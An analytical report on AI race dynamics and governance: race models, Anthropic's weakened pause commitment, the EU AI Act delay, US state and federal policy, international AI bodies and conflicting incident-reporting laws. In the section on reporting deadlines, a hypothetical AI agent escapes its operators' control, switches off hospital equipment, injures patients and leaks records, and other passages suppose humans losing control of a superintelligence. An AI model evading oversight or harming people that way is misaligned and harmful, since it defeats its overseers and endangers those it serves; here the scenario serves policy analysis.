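In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is in score and *m* is a number the paper calls decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

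More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves the odds of winning by more. Luck also changes the result about information. A state that learns its rival's capability may find a wide gap, which lets both relax, or a narrow one, which leads both to cut their precautions sharply. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, open information is more dangerous than secrecy about one's own capability when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. The advice to hide one's capability from rivals, which could be drawn from the 2013 paper, therefore holds only for races in which small leads usually decide the winner.

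Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of open information and a narrow gap. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower stopped treating the American satellite programme as a low priority, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built quickly to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that governments sped up, but they provide less evidence about whether engineers dropped precautions, which is what the model is about.

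Both sides become less careful if the loser also tests dangerous systems along the way, because part of the benefit of each side's caution then goes to its rival. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states affect safety equally, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's mattered, unless both were already at the maximum. AI companies fit a model in which the loser's safety also matters better than they fit the original, since they all train and release models, any of which could cause harm.

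*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which even the risk of a very large disaster doesn't make the competitors stop. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose either side's system carries a 20% chance of a disaster that would hurt both equally. If one side is certain to go ahead, the other can't avoid that risk by waiting, so its choice depends only on the prize for winning, however terrible the disaster would be. The argument fails if waiting would make the rival wait too, or would give someone time to make the system safer.

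Other rivalries leave more room for restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models how states decide when to use a risky technology. In the model, a state that is behind waits until it catches up if the hostility is moderate or the state isn't very capable. The danger comes from a capable state that is behind in a bitter rivalry.

Frontier AI probably lies towards the decisive end of the range. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. AI companies that scale up a working design can predict much better what more chips will bring, and the leading models are close together. A breakthrough in method could still change which company leads, and nobody has measured *m* for AI.

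### From companies to governments

A government faces a similar choice if it believes that safety rules slow its companies down and that a foreign lead would be dangerous. Unlike a company, it can set rules that bind every company in the country. Such rules can relieve the pressure these companies put on one another, but not the pressure from competitors abroad.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues that dropping safety rules doesn't make a country safer. The case for dropping them depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri disputes: that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules cause serious delay, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than weak safeguards take away.

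The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American firms attracted almost 12 times as much private AI investment as Chinese firms in 2024. Abiri points to regulators that became faster without being abolished. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40% by letting firms test products under supervision. The American drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. On security, Abiri expects fewer rules to help hackers and propagandists first, then people seeking biological weapons, and in the long run to leave countries with AI that nobody can control.

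The evidence that leads are short is the strongest, although a short lead can still be useful, as when Anthropic used its head start with Mythos Preview to get software repaired. The evidence on delay is weaker than it looks. Firms that complete a supervised trial may already have been better firms before it started. A drug review of 9.9 months is quick for a drug but longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. A survey that Abiri offers as early evidence about AI rules asked investors about digital assets, not AI. Abiri also cites Chinese regulators' decision to hold back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months as evidence that China regulates AI, but that is a serious delay in a race where leads last about as long.

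Abiri admits that badly designed rules do slow firms down, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. The article makes a good case against assuming that every safety rule is a strategic handicap, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is cheap. Much of its security argument is about harms that haven't happened yet, so it also can't show how much deregulation increases them.

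### Anthropic and the promise to pause

If the models are right, a careful company in a close race can be expected to weaken its precautions and cite its competitors as the reason. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set capability levels at which the company would need stronger safeguards, and implied that it would stop developing a model if those safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Those recommendations now include protection strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models.

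Anthropic said it weakened its promise because of competition. It calls the difficulty a "collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on what it expected its competitors to do.

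In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but the slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. Some of the planned safeguards were beyond the ability of any single company, and the political climate had turned against regulation. International rivalry may have contributed to that climate, since governments had begun to put competitiveness first, but the competitors Anthropic was worried about were other developers.

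Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on competitors that sets out when the company would still delay a highly capable AI model. It would do so if it had a clear lead, with no competitor about to build anything similar. It would also do so if it had strong evidence that all the relevant competitors had effective safeguards, which it would then match. Similarly, in the 2013 model, a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation in the 2013 model.

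The change was smaller than some headlines suggested. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the old policy, from its second version on, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a motive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

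The policy's earlier history suggests that competition can also raise safety standards. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and by March 2026 the number of other companies with one had reached 11. The race model cannot explain this, because its teams gain nothing from a reputation for safety.

### Europe's delay

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the law the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

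Officials gave two explanations. The first was that Europe wasn't ready. The European Commission found that member states were late in naming enforcement authorities, and that the technical standards that companies needed to comply didn't exist yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites the late standards. The second explanation was competitiveness. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the statement announcing the law's adoption, a Cypriot minister called it a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". The background to that statement includes Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy.

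The EU also faced outside pressure. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) describes the original proposal as an attempt to cut red tape, boost competitiveness and head off criticism from big technology companies, and reports that business and the US government had opposed Europe's technology rules. The Commission insisted that simplification was not deregulation.

The details fit both explanations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the delay can't continue indefinitely without another law. The same package banned AI systems that generate nude images of real people and cut the grace period for labelling artificial content from six months to three.

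The stated reasons for the delay included economic rivalry but not a race to superintelligence. The duties concern particular uses of AI, and postponing them does little to help a European company train a frontier model. ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU's AI Office was still due to gain its full enforcement role in August 2026. The delay is better evidence that governments loosen rules to help their economies than that they give up safety for fear of a rival's AI.

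### Washington's changes of direction

The clearest official appeal to rivalry was President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. According to the order, the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with rules his administration considered too burdensome.

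In May 2025 the House of Representatives had already passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't become law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI argued that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine American leadership. A company that operates in 50 states has good reason to want one set of rules regardless of competition with China. But a strict national standard would also meet that need, and the order called for a "minimally burdensome" one. Rivalry was the stated justification for the leniency, even if commercial interests also shaped the policy.

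Trump's executive order couldn't repeal state laws, and states kept passing them. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in July 2026, seven months after the order. California and New York already had laws that make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says voluntary frameworks like its own helped shape those two laws. Opponents of such laws cited rivalry with China, but all three states passed them.

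The federal government then changed course as well. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews lets officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the export order against Anthropic temporarily took two models off the market, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Companies may be free to refuse a review, but they now know that the government can take their products off the market.

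The race models don't predict this, because they include no authority that can stop a team. Rivalry may still have been part of the reason. A government that bars foreigners from using an AI model is treating foreign access as the danger, and a government worried about China has a motive to control American models as well as to speed up their development. But such controls mostly limit who can use a model. They can leave the developer free to train the next one just as fast, with no more safety research than before.

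### A steady fall or swings

Safety standards both loosened and tightened in 2025 and 2026. The US federal government revoked safeguards in January 2025, later attacked state laws, and blocked particular models in June 2026. Anthropic weakened a promise about future models but kept its existing safeguards. The EU postponed some duties and added a ban. Rivalry had a documented role in most of the loosening, though in Europe the rivalry was economic and in Anthropic's case it was mainly between companies. Its role in the tightening is less clear, and state laws arose mostly from concern about catastrophic risks.

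Swings in regulation make it hard for companies to plan. A company can prepare for a strict rule with a known start date, but not easily for an order that arrives after it has released a model. Sudden intervention also works only if officials notice the danger in time, whereas a standing rule applies before anyone has noticed it.

Safety standards can also improve too slowly to keep up with growing risks. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90% of 100 dangerous attempts to misuse its models in one year, so ten succeed. The next year the safeguards stop 95%, but more capable models attract 400 attempts, so 20 succeed, doubling the harm. Anthropic's new policy requires it to report publicly every three to six months on the gap between its safeguards and what it thinks the industry needs, but Williams and Freund point out that the company still largely grades itself.

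## Do international institutions weaken or adapt?

National safety rules don't bind rivals abroad, so governments that want a limit to apply to everyone have to agree on it, usually through an international institution. In 2026 they set up several new bodies for AI and gave some existing ones more to do, but none of them can limit the pace or capability of frontier AI. This activity could be the start of real authority or could hide the loss of it.

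### Telling erosion from adaptation

Anyone looking for erosion in an institution has to know what it had before. Four kinds of change are fairly easy to check.

| What to check | Erosion | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | States withdraw or stop attending | States join, including those that would have to give something up |
| Compliance | Members break rules they had accepted | Members follow the rules even when it costs them |
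| Mandate | It lapses, or members narrow it | Members renew or widen it |
| Money | Members cut or withhold funds | Members pay for new work |

If states refuse to give an institution a new power, it has stayed the same rather than weakened, although it may fall further behind the technology. New institutions are the hardest to judge because their members have had little time to break their commitments, and many of those commitments are too vague to tell whether a member has broken them.

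### How rivalry could weaken institutions

The countries with the most advanced AI would give up the most by accepting limits. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agreement without these two countries would leave out most frontier AI, and neither is likely to accept limits that the other escapes.

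States can also take an issue to whichever forum suits them. In November 2025 the largely Chinese World Internet Conference report recommended a global framework centred on the United Nations. Eight months later China launched a separate organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The United States has often preferred arrangements with companies. In September 2026, for instance, President Trump gathered leading executives to sign a deal that relies mostly on companies regulating themselves (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

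Rival organisations can then divide the countries between them. Suppose 100 countries want to warn one another about dangerous models. In a single organisation, all 4,950 pairs of countries can exchange warnings. If 60 join one organisation and 40 join another, and the two don't share information, only 2,550 pairs can, or 52%. If the United States and China are in different organisations, the most important pair can't exchange warnings.

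Even a united organisation would have trouble checking what AI companies told it. Companies hold most of the expertise and evidence, and regulators mostly rely on what developers report or on the access they voluntarily grant. Chatham House points out that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. This imbalance would exist even without rivalry, which gives companies another reason for secrecy.

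Diplomacy is also slow compared with the technology. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. The UN's new forum on AI meets in July 2026 and again in May 2027. If the trend continues, agents will be able to handle tasks about 2.7 to 5.7 times as large at the time of the second meeting as at the first. Most negotiations are slow even when the participants aren't rivals, but a country that is ahead in AI has a reason to prolong them.

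### The United Nations

The new Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states invited along with companies, scientists and civil society groups. Brookings reports that six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give first priority to capacity-building, which means help with computing power, skills and public services. Most other groups put safety first. Chatham House likewise finds that countries without frontier developers care more about access to AI than about restricting it. But capacity-building and safety overlap, because a country without AI engineers can't check whether a foreign model is safe.

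The United States did not withdraw, but it sent working-level officials, which suggests that the government didn't expect the meeting to decide much. A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

The Dialogue is new, so it has had little authority to lose. Its broad participation is a modest adaptation, but its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly will then have to decide whether to renew the mandate, and that decision will be better evidence of the Dialogue's authority than the attendance in Geneva was.

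The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more secure, with 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Governments that distrust each other may find such a panel easier to accept, though they still have to decide what to do. The panel gives poorer countries evidence they couldn't gather alone, which makes it the UN's clearest adaptation to AI so far. But it can't compel companies to disclose anything, and if the Dialogue lapses, it will lose the main forum for discussing its reports.

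At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists his suggested starting points as safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, concentrated on investment in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries with few of their own.

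Guterres took the request to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. His request isn't binding, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Participants at a Brookings discussion in July were already sceptical that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, which is less than Guterres is asking for.

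### Smaller groups

Smaller groups can move faster than the UN, and some have money or chips to offer. They can also draw attention away from rules that would include everyone.

#### The G7

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. Its leaders discussed AI supply chains and sharing information about incidents, and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. But the leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for developers to report how they manage risks, in their texts.

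A voluntary scheme depends partly on political attention, so the omission is a mild sign that the scheme is weakening. But officials had updated it only a month earlier, and no member had withdrawn. Some participants in the Brookings discussion also counted a G7 initiative on open-source AI among the summer's successes. Having executives at the lunch could help leaders get information that companies hold, but it also lets those companies argue against limits on themselves.

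#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in December 2025. Ten partners joined at the June summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU itself, bringing the total to 24. By August there were 25, according to the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2026).

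The State Department also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In November ten governments, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed another declaration and proposed five working groups. Because this was a new document, the smaller number of signatories doesn't mean the initiative has shrunk.

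Membership has grown quickly, but what members get is less clear. Several participants in the Brookings discussion complained that there was no public framework or roadmap. After Washington restricted Fable 5, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or how much officials had spent.

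Pax Silica may be an adaptation to insecure supply chains, but it does little to manage dangerous models. The statement on AI could even make safety rules harder to agree on, because its signatories have promised to favour growth.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Three more countries also joined late, bringing the organisation to 37 members by early August.

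WAICO will have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Its priorities are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, asks whether WAICO will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. WAICO's members account for nearly half of the world's land and population, but most have limited technology of their own.

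Participants in the Brookings discussion thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said it had no Western members and few African ones, though ten of the 29 founders were African and three more African countries joined within weeks. The criticism about commitments is stronger, because training courses and shared models might help members a great deal but would not require a developer in Beijing or Shanghai to slow down.

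Pax Silica and WAICO could split the world into two camps, as several participants feared, but the division is incomplete. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7's discussions in June and signed WAICO's agreement in July. Guterres attended the WAICO signing and has continued to promote the UN's own forum. Joining several groups is sensible for a country that mainly wants technology. The danger of a split is greater if an American or Chinese supplier later makes access to its technology depend on leaving the other group, or if the two groups adopt incompatible standards.

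#### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) says the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

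Companies made promises alongside governments in the Paris Call, and their participation could provide some of the evidence that intergovernmental bodies lack. The promise about testing is almost impossible to break, because each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. The promise to alert other signatories to serious accidents will be easier to judge. If a signatory has such an accident and promptly warns the others despite the embarrassment, the Call will have changed behaviour, which the number of signatures can't show.

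### The autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. These talks are a better test than the new AI forums of whether states will accept binding law, because most governments say they are willing to negotiate and the subject is narrower than frontier AI.

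In 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for bans and restrictions by 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026). They repeated the call in August 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that November's review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules. By the middle of that conference, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

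But the convention works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a decision. If each of 128 countries independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28%. Governments do influence one another, and many would rather not object alone, but a powerful state can do so more easily. If all 98 supporters were parties to the convention, they made up about 77% of its members, enough for a two-thirds majority if the rules had allowed a vote.

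On 21 November the conference failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covered such weapons. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

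Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both descriptions are fair. No party withdrew, and the talks adapted by moving from discussion to drafting a text. But the UN missed its own deadline for binding rules, and the text may still be voluntary after two more years of work.

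The result supports the claim that powerful states avoid limits on themselves, but it doesn't show that the race for frontier AI caused the refusal. Russia builds few leading models but has strong military reasons to resist restrictions, and the convention's consensus rule is much older than today's AI companies.

The majority could negotiate elsewhere. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. Most of the world's states joined their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use and restrain many armies, but probably not those with the most advanced systems.

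### Decline with other causes

Some of the clearest recent losses for international institutions have little to do with AI. The United States has withdrawn from climate agreements, human rights bodies and the World Health Organization, and it has cut foreign aid. Chatham House says spending cuts have widened the UN's gap in technical skill and speed. By contrast, Pax Silica, WAICO and the UN's two new AI bodies all gained members or participants in 2026.

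If the AI race were the main cause of institutional decline, AI forums should be doing worse than comparable forums on other subjects. In an invented example, a government sends ministers to 60% of AI meetings and 60% of health meetings. Five years later, the figures are 30% for AI and 40% for health. Attendance has fallen by 30 points for AI and 20 for health, so at most about ten points of the AI decline can be attributed to something specific to AI meetings. Even that difference could reflect poor organisation or a dislike of the forum rather than the AI race. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for real AI bodies, which are mostly too new to have a trend.

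AI can still worsen a decline that began for other reasons. A weakened UN has fewer specialists to assess models. A government that already distrusts international bodies has another reason to avoid them if it thinks their rules would make it lose a decisive lead. General rivalry between the United States and China might also be a common cause of weaker cooperation on health and AI.

AI-generated falsehoods may also weaken international institutions. Guterres told the Security Council that such falsehoods had already undermined trust in institutions and political processes. That may be true, but Chatham House traces falling trust in media, governments and science across democracies over two decades, most of which passed before today's generative models existed.

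Discussions of global AI governance have continued since March 2026, when a Chatham House paper claimed that competition had brought them to a standstill. The paper predates the Dialogue in Geneva, the drafting mandate on weapons and the US-China agreement on an incident channel. Its description still fits discussions of binding limits for frontier AI.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that ordinary diplomacy will end the deadlock. It argues that a substantial and durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing becomes clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. At present, a government that accepts limits would immediately lose growth or military advantage, while the benefit would be uncertain and shared with every other country.

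Suppose a government would lose 10 points by accepting a limit on AI development, and 100 points in a disaster that the limit could prevent. If officials think the limit has a 5% chance of preventing such a disaster, it is worth only 5 points to them and they refuse. After a serious accident, they might raise their estimate to 30%, even though the danger itself may not have changed. The limit is then worth 30 points to them, and they accept it.

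The response to the Chernobyl accident provides some evidence that international institutions adapt. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion. It covered warnings to other countries, which had clearly been inadequate. Governments didn't adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

A crisis may, however, come too late for institutions to adapt. The UN's scientific panel warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, governments may no longer be able to act on it. After an AI-enabled cyberattack, governments might be able to restore the damaged systems and change the rules before the next one. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might have no later chance to apply what they had learned. The crisis argument therefore works best for disasters that are frightening but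 recoverable, and nobody can ensure that those come first.

Rules made in a hurry may also be poor. Officials might concentrate on the type of model involved in the last accident and overlook a more dangerous one. They would need technical advice within days, and most of the people able to give it work for the companies being regulated. A government might use the emergency to gain powers it already wanted. Chatham House itself thinks no existing institution looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis.

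A crisis might not produce cooperation. If American officials blamed a Chinese laboratory for an attack, or Chinese officials blamed an American one, fear could strengthen the case for racing to develop AI. Governments are more likely to cooperate when they agree on what happened and think it could happen to any of them. Common evidence and habits of sharing information would help, but governments have to develop them before a crisis.

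States agreed on the nuclear convention quickly, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. After an AI incident, the UN panel could help establish what happened, and the Paris Call's signatories have promised to share alerts, but no international agency has the authority to demand a report from the developer.

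## Do conflicting national laws make the danger worse?

After a serious AI accident, several national and state authorities can demand a report from the developer. Each has its own definition of an accident, its own deadline and its own fines. This is legal fragmentation, and it takes three forms. There is a gap when no law covers a harm, or when nobody can enforce the law that does. A duplicated duty requires a company to do much the same thing for two governments. In a direct conflict, a company can obey one government only by breaking another's law.

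Gaps between national laws could add to the danger by letting a careless developer move to a country with weaker rules. Today's laws make that harder because they mostly apply based on where a developer's customers are, not where the developer is. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are available to people in those states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets this to mean every major frontier developer in the world. A company that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still have to obey these laws unless it gave up all three markets. Models that a company keeps for its own use are easier to move. New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a company could sell an older model there while using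 a more dangerous one in another country.

Duplicate reporting duties mainly take up time, which can matter in the first hours after an accident, when the engineers who understand it have to stop it and also explain it to the lawyers who write the reports. A direct conflict between laws can be worse, because a company that can't obey both governments may say nothing until it has legal advice. Conflicts become more likely as states apply their laws beyond their own territory, since more governments then claim authority over the same event.

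### One accident and six deadlines

Suppose a large American developer sells an AI agent that manages hospital computers, and runs part of the service from servers in China. The agent escapes its operators' control and switches off equipment, which injures patients in California, New York and France. It also publishes the records of two million Chinese and several thousand European patients. The developer realises what has happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027. The table uses a single clock for all the deadlines.

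| Who must be told | Time allowed | Deadline | Penalty for failing to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial office of China's cyberspace regulator | 4 hours | Monday, 1 p.m. | Fines under other Chinese laws, severe if delay or concealment causes serious harm |
| A suitable police or safety authority in the United States | 24 hours, if people are still in imminent danger | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Same as for the state reports below |
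| New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days | Saturday 6 February | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
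| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 February | Up to $1 million per violation |

Illinois is on the list even though nobody there was hurt, because its law, like the other two state laws, concerns incidents involving a developer's models, wherever the victims are.

The Chinese deadline comes from measures on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that they also apply to foreign companies operating networks in China. It gives a leak of more than a million people's data as an example of a reportable incident. Operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour to report, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). For the most serious incidents, the provincial office then has an hour to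 tell the national regulator. If the developer ran no network in China, the duty would probably fall on the Chinese hospitals instead.

The EU's Code of Practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The leak of European records falls under the five-day deadline. But the Code is voluntary. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act itself requires a report "without undue delay", so a developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

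The reporting periods also start at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The EU's starts when a signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A developer that suspected the agent on Monday but confirmed its involvement on Thursday might argue that California's 15 days began on Thursday.

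None of this forces the developer to break a law. No authority objects to an early report, so a company that reported to all of them by Monday lunchtime would meet every deadline. The duties apply together, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the current text of New York's law, calls them "cumulative" with duties under other laws. The American reports are also short. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The European report is longer, starting with seven items that include the chain of events and the response. The developer has to update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days.

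American state laws have also grown more alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then borrowed most of its law from the other two states. All three define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, which weakens companies' argument that a "patchwork" of state laws calls for a single federal one.

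Illinois added a new requirement that, from 1 January 2028, large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit adds cost but doesn't create a conflict, because a developer can have one without breaking any rule in California or New York.

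A federal reporting law could reduce duplication further. The three states let their agencies accept equivalent federal rules in place of their own, although Illinois would require the federal rules to include audits. The states make no such allowance for foreign rules, so a developer that sends a full report to Brussels must still send a shorter one to New York.

The fines differ far more than the deadlines. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that ignored its duties in all three American states would risk $3 million for a first offence, or 0.03% of its revenue. In Europe it would risk $300 million. The company's lawyers are therefore likely to give the European duty the most attention, even though New York's deadline comes first.

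The order in which governments find out could matter more than the paperwork. If the developer took all the time the laws allow, Chinese officials would hear about the accident 68 hours before New York officials. The state laws let state officials forward reports to the federal government but don't require it, so Washington might not hear at all. American officials who learned that Beijing had known for days might suspect the company of disloyalty, or China of involvement, even though different deadlines were the only cause of the delay.

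### What falls between the laws

A rival state or criminal group that stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Code of Practice requires the developer to report such a theft within five days. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, since otherwise it does not count as a critical safety incident. The developer might still tell the federal government to get help, but it might also prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

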